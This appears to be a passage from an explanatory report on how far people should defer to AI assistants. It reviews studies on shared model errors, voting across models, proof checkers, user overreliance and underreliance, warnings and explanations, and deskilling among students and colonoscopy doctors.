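In Group A, all the shared mistakes fall on the same ten questions. In Group B, each pair of models shares a different ten, so at least one model is right on every question, though the others often outvote it. Studying the models two at a time would give identical results for both groups. But a unanimous answer is always right in Group B, while in Group A it is wrong one time in seven.

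Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models would have been about 2.1%.

The 5.2% may be too high. Chen's best model scored only 83.6% on these problems, drawn from the MATH-500 set, whereas Althoubi's much smaller reasoning models scored about 95% on the full set. Chen's problems may have been harder than average for the set, or the automatic grader may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. If it rejected them from every model, it would have counted a solved problem as one that every model got wrong. But few people consult 67 models. Adding a model to a group can't raise the share of problems that every model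 gets wrong, so someone who asked just two or three of these models would find them all wrong at least as often, and probably more often.

How often every model fails on the same question depends heavily on the question's format. On the multiple-choice version of GPQA Diamond, Chen found no question out of 130 on which all of 52 models failed. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked for written answers. Every model failed on ten of the 79, or 12.7%, with a margin of error from 6% to 22%, although at least one model had answered each of them correctly in multiple-choice form. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, since a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and with dozens of models at least one usually guesses correctly. People rarely give an assistant four options, so the 12.7% is closer to what they would experience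 with questions this hard.

Obscure subjects can produce the same result with fewer models. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). A user who asked all four models any of those 172 questions would have seen no disagreement.

### Taking a vote

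Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their mistakes tended to reinforce each other.

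Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose scores averaged about 75% and went as low as 57.7%. A tenant in Bogotá who did not know which assistant to trust on Colombian law would have done better by taking a vote than by picking a model at random, and better still by looking up the test results and using the top scorer. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the majority vote also scored lower than the best model on one set of sentences (77.7% versus 84.2%).

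An all-wrong rate can include failures that are due as much to the questions as to the models. Of the five questions that all 15 models answered incorrectly, one asked about a resolution whose text the models never received, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose something more specific.

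### Disagreement as a warning

When AI assistants share mistakes, their agreement loses more value as evidence than their disagreement does. If one assistant says two medicines are safe together and another says they are not, at least one is wrong, however similar their training.

In Kohli's main test, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. At least one model dissented on the other 681 items, and the majority was right on only 63.1% of those. About 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes were therefore on contested items. A user who rechecked every contested answer would have found nearly 90% of the mistakes, but would also have rechecked about 430 correct answers.

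A single second opinion reveals less. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two models exposed about 40% of the more accurate one's mistakes. Even so, if an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and each mistake costs $500, as in the earlier example, catching 40% of the mistakes saves $10 per question on average (5% × 40% × $500). For most people, the time it takes to type the question into a second assistant is worth much less than that. The saving depends on what the user does next, because a disagreement doesn't show which assistant is wrong. The patient still has to read the leaflet or ring the pharmacist.

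In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), researchers using a model to translate programs tried a second model to save money. The second model disagreed with the first about one piece of code, which led them to a faulty translation they had already accepted. They treat agreement as weak evidence that code is correct, and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should check it.

A company could build this kind of warning into its assistant. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the words were according to the second model. In their example, a Llama model wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigns that year a low probability. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this measure separated right answers from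 wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For some pairs of models answering trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty worked better. All the models were small, so it is unclear how much the method would add to a leading assistant.

### Documents and people

People share mistakes too, but apparently fewer than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people's judgments of the same sentences were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. By the same formula, the correlation between their errors was roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the right answer was whatever most of the human judges chose. The judges were also ordinary readers assessing everyday sentences. Pharmacists who trained from the same textbooks may share more mistakes.

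The value of a pharmacist's second opinion depends on how the pharmacist reaches it. A pharmacist who works from the patient's record may notice a third medicine that the patient never mentioned to any assistant, but one who types the question into the assistant the patient has already used adds very little. The patient can usually find out how the pharmacist reached the answer by asking, which is harder to do with a model.

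A medicine leaflet is a different kind of check, because the assistant may have learned its answer from the leaflet or from pages based on it. If the leaflet is wrong, the assistant may well repeat the mistake, and their agreement won't expose it. But a patient who checks the leaflet is relying on the leaflet itself, not on the agreement. The patient can still catch errors introduced between the leaflet and the answer, such as a garbled dose or a confusion between two drugs with similar names.

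That protection disappears if a model wrote the document, so a regulator's website or the leaflet in the packet is safer than the first page that seems to agree.

### Mechanical tests and proof checkers

Mathematicians can check proofs with a method that shares almost nothing with a language model. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and previous steps. The program applies fixed rules and isn't trained on human text, so fluent arguments and popular misconceptions don't affect it. It checks a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

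In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anyone relying on one of the others has to either get a mathematician to read the proof or trust the model.

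Proof checkers are good at catching sign errors. If a step needs a minus and the proof has a plus, the step doesn't follow and the checker rejects it. Agreement from any number of other models that the proof looks right wouldn't give the same assurance. But if the wrong sign is in the theorem itself or in a definition, the checker may accept a valid proof of something nobody meant to claim.

Once a checker has accepted a proof, the main remaining question is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, a theorem that begins "for every even prime number greater than 2" is true whatever comes next, because there are no such numbers. A checker will accept a proof of it, and a hurried reader may think the result is important. Conventions can also mislead readers. In Lean's standard mathematical library, one divided by zero equals zero, so a formal statement about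 fractions can differ from the textbook version in cases the author forgot to exclude.

If the same model writes the manuscript, the formal statement and the proof, it can repeat one misunderstanding of the problem in all three. A mathematician therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. They should also confirm that the code proves the paper's main theorem rather than a minor step, and that it doesn't assume anything the paper claims to prove. This can take far less time than checking the whole argument, because a theorem that fits on half a page may have a proof hundreds of pages long. A layperson can then rely on the proof checker to establish that the proof is valid and on the mathematician to explain what it proves. Neither person can find out by running the code whether the result is new or worth having.

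Everyday mechanical tests have the same strengths and the same limitation. A spreadsheet will add up a household budget correctly regardless of the total the assistant gave, but it won't reveal a missing bill. Running a program shows whether it works on the cases someone thought to try. *Beyond Leaderboards* makes the related point that passing a set of tests is only as reassuring as the tests are thorough. If the assistant wrote the program and its tests, both may rest on the same misreading of what the user wanted.

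Nothing similar can prove that two medicines are safe together, because their safety depends on what happens in people's bodies. The closest thing is the interaction database that a pharmacy's software uses. It returns the same entry for a given pair of drugs, however the patient phrases the question and whatever answer they hope for. But a patient who relies on that entry is deferring to whoever wrote it.

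## Experiments on how people rely on assistants

A link, a confidence figure or a second opinion helps only if people use it to decide which answers to accept. Researchers test this by giving people an assistant that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they accept its answers. They call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. For example, a patient overrelies on an assistant if they take two medicines together because it wrongly said the combination was safe, and underrelies if they put up with a headache all night because they didn't believe it when it correctly said the combination was safe.

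### How researchers measure reliance

Many experiments borrow a design from older research on human advice, in which a person answers a question alone, sees advice and then gives a final answer. Suppose a nurse answers 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines this way, and the assistant is right on 80 of them.

| | Assistant right (80) | Assistant wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first answer already matches | 58 | 8 |
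| Nurse disagrees, then switches | 18 | 9 |
| Nurse disagrees and keeps their own answer | 4 | 3 |

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main measures. The simplest is agreement. The nurse ended up agreeing with 17 of the assistant's 20 wrong answers (85%), but had already made the same mistake alone on eight of them. The switch fraction excludes those eight because it counts only questions on which the nurse and the assistant initially disagreed. On these, the nurse switched in 9 of 12 cases when the assistant was wrong (75%) and 18 of 22 when it was right (82%), so they could barely tell good advice from bad.

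The nurse still improves from 70 right answers to 79. Accepting every answer would have given 80, because the nurse rejected four right answers and only three wrong ones. For numerical estimates, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If the nurse thinks a drug stays in the blood for 10 hours, the assistant's estimate is 20 and the nurse settles on 16, the weight is 0.6.

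These measures fit chatbots poorly. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a user may accept one sentence of an answer and doubt the next, or reject a recommendation but keep its framing of the problem. Career advice may also have no right answer to score against.

Overreliance in this sense isn't always irrational, since checking can take more effort than it's worth. An experiment shows bad judgement only if people could have told, with reasonable effort, which answers to doubt.

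### Users' confidence in an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from an answer's wording if it is right. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models, most with explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right without seeing any confidence figure from the model. The researchers used AUROC (0.5 is chance) to compare how well these estimates and the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

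| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had fairly useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the users. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were. This overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone who assumed the models would do about as well as usual would have overestimated their accuracy.

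Longer explanations made people more confident in an assistant's answers but no better at judging which were correct. Some participants saw long explanations, short explanations, and answers with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Confidence rose with length, but the AUROC of users' confidence, which measures how well it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was about the same for the long explanations (0.54) as for the bare answers (0.57). A patient who feels reassured because an assistant wrote four paragraphs about two medicines should probably disregard that reassurance.

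In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so following the model was sensible even though it was wrong about half the time.

### Accepting wrong answers

People sometimes follow a chatbot on problems they could have solved alone. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions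 made it right on some questions and wrong on others.

Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying people for each right answer and telling them how they had done changed their overall performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right, as it did under time pressure. People who trusted AI more, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking less, were more likely to follow the chatbot into mistakes.

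The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Since people can't accept an answer they haven't seen, the figure presumably covers only the questions on which they consulted the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from handing a defined task to a calculator. The accuracy figures alone don't show how closely people checked the answers, because someone could read a wrong explanation carefully and still believe it. They also don't show that following the chatbot is a bad policy. If the gain when the chatbot is right and the loss when it is wrong stayed the same at other error rates, having it would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than 62.5% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the average gain would be 23 points.

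In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues randomly assigned people to research products, such as cars, with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. The AI group finished faster and made fewer but more complex queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI's information was reliable, but they relied too much on that information when it was wrong. They still reported a better experience overall, so satisfaction with an assistant is poor evidence that its answers are good.

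### Deciding whether to check

Those experiments gave people little else to consult. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants check other sources, as people can at home. Each of 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question it further, search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

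Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of habit. 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether they looked. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from the chatbot's own links.

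Opening more web pages did not predict more right answers, but this is weak evidence against searching. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results, so people who checked it were likely to find a page with the same wrong answer. A patient who checks a chatbot's answer about a medicine against its leaflet is much less likely to be misled this way.

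The same experiment showed underreliance. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected its wrong answers more often, but also its right ones, and did slightly worse overall. They rated difficulty after answering, though, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided the chatbot was wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) notes that other researchers have also seen people reject advice that would have improved their results. Underreliance gets less attention, perhaps because ignoring good advice rarely leaves a record of the mistake.

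A friendly manner seems to make people more likely to agree with a chatbot. About half of the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with the neutral chatbot. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore raise agreement in general, although Yazan and colleagues treat the effect as a particular danger when answers are wrong. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy.

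### How people work with an assistant on longer tasks

People often ask an assistant to help with a piece of work, and in those cases they don't accept its output at a single moment. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they used GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the model's responses, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel information. On those two tasks, they measured overreliance by how many of the errors remained in the finished work.

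People who kept fewer errors tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot and to edit what they pasted. When planning the trip, heavy reliers copied and pasted five or six times in some one-minute stretches, often whole paragraphs, compared with one to three times for light reliers. This difference is partly built into the measure, because people who paste more text also paste more errors. Some patterns are also based on little data, including one that came from only nine people.

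The nine participants paused over the survival task, apparently because they were suspicious, and then questioned the chatbot about its answer. One wrote that after they explained their disagreement, "it convinced me." The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so the experiment exaggerates how firmly an ordinary assistant would stick to a wrong answer. But it shows how someone who rightly doubts a wrong answer can come to believe it after asking the same assistant whether it is sure.

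### Lay people making medical decisions

An assistant's score on a medical test doesn't show how well patients will do with it. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues that used ten clinical scenarios, members of the public had to identify a relevant condition and choose what to do next. Some used a leading language model, and others used whatever they normally would. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, report that people with a model did worse on both tasks than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

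Model mistakes are therefore only part of the problem. A patient may leave out an important symptom, or the model may list the right condition among several and the patient may pick the wrong one. Neither failure is overreliance in the usual sense, and the second could count as underreliance. Someone deciding whether to trust an assistant about their health would learn more from a test of patients using it than from the model's exam results.

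### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Assistants commonly display a reminder that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on such cues and found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. In one study, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. This makes sense, since the same message appears above right and wrong answers and so doesn't help students tell them apart.

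More specific information seems to work better. According to the review, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. For the patient with two medicines, the warning "often wrong about rare combinations" would be more useful than "can make mistakes". But none of the reviewed studies compared topics within one experiment, so nobody has shown that people are more careful about medicines than about film trivia.

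Steyvers and colleagues found that people had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the responses in which this wording matched the model's own confidence. Users' confidence became a better guide to which answers were right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because users who doubted an answer had no better one to replace it with and couldn't look it up, as they could have outside the experiment.

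The results were better when people could do further research. In a second experiment on consumer choice, Spatharioti and colleagues used colours to highlight parts of the AI's response that might be wrong. People noticed substantially more of the errors and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures stayed about the same.

In a study of medical questions by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, some participants saw an AI's answer with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Stated uncertainty can help only if the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues report that searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

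### Sources and explanations

Blanchard and colleagues found that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping people check it. Explanations also made people rate responses more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions.

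Other studies report better results from explanations, at least when the model is right. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims either with ChatGPT's help or by reading Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy. So whether such explanations help overall depends on how often the model is wrong.

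Whether an explanation helps probably also depends on whether the reader can check the reasoning. If an assistant shows the steps of a sum, most adults can find a mistake in them. If it says two medicines are safe together because different enzymes break them down, most patients can't check that, and the explanation only makes the answer longer. A pharmacist might spot an error at once. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three questions: whether an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, whether it seems sensible to a reader, and whether it helps the reader decide. An explanation can seem sensible without reflecting the computation or helping the reader decide.

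Sources may help less outside the laboratory, because few people open them and some may be reassured just by seeing a link.

An organisation's name may reassure people too, sometimes with reason. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. So a customer who asks an airline's own chatbot about its refund policy may have some protection if the answer is wrong, unlike someone who asks a general assistant. Blanchard and colleagues found little direct research on whether people check such chatbots' answers less.

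### Thinking first and visible reasoning

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking them to give their own first. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested some on decisions about nutrition, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues think such measures can reduce overreliance, but Liu and colleagues warn that the measures also take effort and can lead people to reject good advice.

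The lighter reliers in Liu's experiment behaved as if they had made it a rule to form their own answer first. One said they had a rough outline in mind before using the chatbot, and another corrected its summary using their own understanding of the article. This doesn't show that thinking first made them more careful, because people who are already careful may be more likely to think first. But forming an answer first gives a person something to compare with the assistant's, and a disagreement is a useful warning that they would otherwise miss. This helps most on subjects the person knows something about, since a patient's guess about two unfamiliar medicines, for example, is a poor check on the assistant's answer.

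The case that visible reasoning encourages deference is mostly theoretical so far. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that it does, and recommends that designers stop having models give users reasons for their answers. That recommendation seems premature without experiments comparing the same answers with and without the reasoning steps. The results on explanation length suggest that showing many steps could raise users' confidence without improving their judgement, but a reader who can follow the steps might also find a mistake in them.

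### When an AI gives the second opinion

An AI's opinion can also change how people see a doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a study led by Penn State researchers in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

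Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. Disagreement raised perceived uncertainty most among those who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people.

It can be reasonable to trust a doctor more when a second source agrees, but only if that source would probably have objected to a bad recommendation. The researchers presumably decided in advance whether CareBot would agree, in which case its opinion gave no information about the patient, but participants had no way of knowing this. A patient whose real doctor consults an AI is often in a similar position, and could ask what information the AI had and whether it saw the doctor's view before giving its own.

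In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who tended to consult other AI tools, including the summaries in search engines, answered more questions correctly. But the same person did no better on questions where they consulted these tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from other traits of people who seek a second AI opinion, and advising everyone to seek one might not improve their answers.

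### Errors in the laboratory and in everyday use

Half of the chatbot's answers in that experiment were wrong, far more than most people see in ordinary use. A person who accepts every answer would get half the questions wrong in such an experiment, but perhaps one in twenty in ordinary use. The experiments therefore exaggerate the total harm from accepting answers unchecked. But they may understate how often people would accept any particular wrong answer, because someone who has just seen 19 good answers has less reason to suspect the twentieth.

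The stakes were also low. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour plus a 10p bonus for each right answer, so the bonus equalled the pay for about half a minute. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, many participants had no good reason to open another page. They might behave quite differently if they were about to take two tablets, but testing this by giving them wrong advice would be unethical.

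Most sessions were also short. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* took about 20 minutes on average, and those in Liu's study about an hour and a half. More than half of the first group already used chatbots every day, but a single session can't show how their habits formed, whether a year with one assistant makes people better at spotting its mistakes, or whether it has any lasting effect on their skills.

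Companies have since replaced the models in these experiments with better ones. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but found that newer models got most of them right, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the errors that remain in better models to be more convincing and harder to detect. If so, people may see fewer wrong answers but accept a larger share of them, and an experiment that measures only that share will make a safer assistant look more dangerous.

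## Studies of what deference does to understanding, skill and variety of opinion

Deferring to an assistant can do harm even when its answers are correct. The person deferring might not understand them, or might lose the ability to work them out. If many people deferred in this way, their opinions would also become less useful as checks on one another.

### Understanding as a separate good

Suppose an assistant correctly tells a nurse that two medicines are safe together because different enzymes break them down. The nurse believes this and can repeat it. Then the patient starts a third medicine that blocks one of those enzymes. If the nurse doesn't see that this could raise the blood level of one of the first two medicines, the nurse knew the reason without understanding it.

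The philosopher Alison Hills, writing about moral questions, treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in their own words, draw the conclusion from them, and do the same when the case changes slightly. A person who has been told the reasons still has to develop these abilities.

Jäger argues against preemption in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) on the grounds that a person who wants to understand something needs to keep the reasons that preemption requires them to set aside. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) adds that whether a source is an authority depends on what the person wants, since one source may know more while another understands more. On one of his definitions, an authority must also be able and prepared to help people reach their own goals in the subject, which takes some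 skill at teaching. By that standard, an assistant that answers at once may be an authority for a patient who only wants to know whether to take the tablets, but not for a student of pharmacology.

One reply is that people already get by without understanding most subjects. Hardwig believed more than he could have investigated in one lifetime, and Zagzebski calls deference a "strategy for intellectual economy". A nurse who doesn't work through the chemistry, for example, has more time for patients.

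This reply is convincing if people spend the saved effort on something worthwhile, but the evidence for that is mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. But these students were in a supervised session with little else to do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. Nobody assigned those students to use AI, so this is weaker evidence about cause, but it is closer to how people study at home.

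The reply also works better for some subjects than others. A nurse loses little by never understanding boilers, but loses more by never understanding drug interactions, because they are part of the job and each patient's case differs a little from the last.

### Control over one's own beliefs

Epistemic agency is the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that AI can weaken this control even when people remain free to think what they like. His example is Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science doesn't support this. She is free to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder if somebody targets her with propaganda, if she never comes across opposing views, or if AI keeps showing her statistical correlations that seem to support her old belief.

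Coeckelbergh is mainly concerned with social media, and he offers an argument rather than measurements. Only part of the argument applies to assistants. Choosing to defer to a good source is itself a way of controlling one's beliefs, and Claire might do well to ask an assistant about race and science. But when a belief needs revising, someone who holds it only because the assistant said so can't tell which new facts are relevant, as with the nurse and the third medicine. They can ask again only if it occurs to them that something has changed.

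### Practising with an assistant

The best-known experiment on skill took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part, over four 90-minute sessions.

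| | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No detectable deficit |

The figures are in Fan (2026), *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of this research. A student in the chatbot group who judged their progress by their practice scores would have badly misjudged it. The tutor result suggests that design can prevent the harm, but it doesn't prove that the harm was zero, and the experiment covered one subject in one school.

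Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, test more cleanly what happens when the AI's answers are right, because they gave the assistant the correct solutions in advance. In their first experiment, adults solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

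That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak students with an AI could pass by copying. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

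In the second experiment, the results also varied with how people said they had used the AI.

| Group | Share of the AI group | Problems solved after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| Never had access | – | 77% |

The people who asked for hints could have been more able or more motivated to begin with, so the results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless and asking for answers is harmful. The people who ignored the AI probably did differ in this way, because they scored 12 points higher than those who never had access, despite having much the same experience. However, the groups' scores on three easy problems beforehand did not differ significantly.

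The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and nobody earned more for a right answer. The control group had also had more practice at fractions. So the experiments are evidence that people learn less when an assistant does the work, but they can't show that people lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly says that this group of trials does not by itself establish durable skill loss. In one trial that Fan reviews, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

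Assisted work is also a poor guide to what a person can do alone. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI, and varied the cost of each request for help. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who had asked for help did worse once the AI was removed, and predictions of their unassisted performance based on their assisted scores were too high.

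### Doctors who have used AI

Most of the evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The tool is much narrower than a chat assistant, but hospitals record how often each doctor finds adenomas, which provides a measure of skill.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies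 by 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience.

The doctors may have got worse at looking for adenomas, but other things could have changed too. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed, and that the researchers didn't make clear how they selected the patients or report how long doctors spent examining each bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

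A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
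| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the tool, since it didn't raise their detection rate. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

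In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish study as an early signal and concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are. Training with AI from the start may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with it later had better results, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors.

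Even if doctors do lose unaided skill, that loss has to be weighed against what the AI adds. In 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. A patient whose doctor always has a working tool may therefore still be better off. However, Budzyń and colleagues note that some of the doctors in those trials may already have grown used to AI. If that had worsened their unaided results, the trials would overstate the benefit.

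### Losing the ability to notice errors

A person could reasonably give up a skill that an assistant will always supply. Few people regret being slow at long division, for example. But having the skill often lets a person notice when the assistant is wrong.

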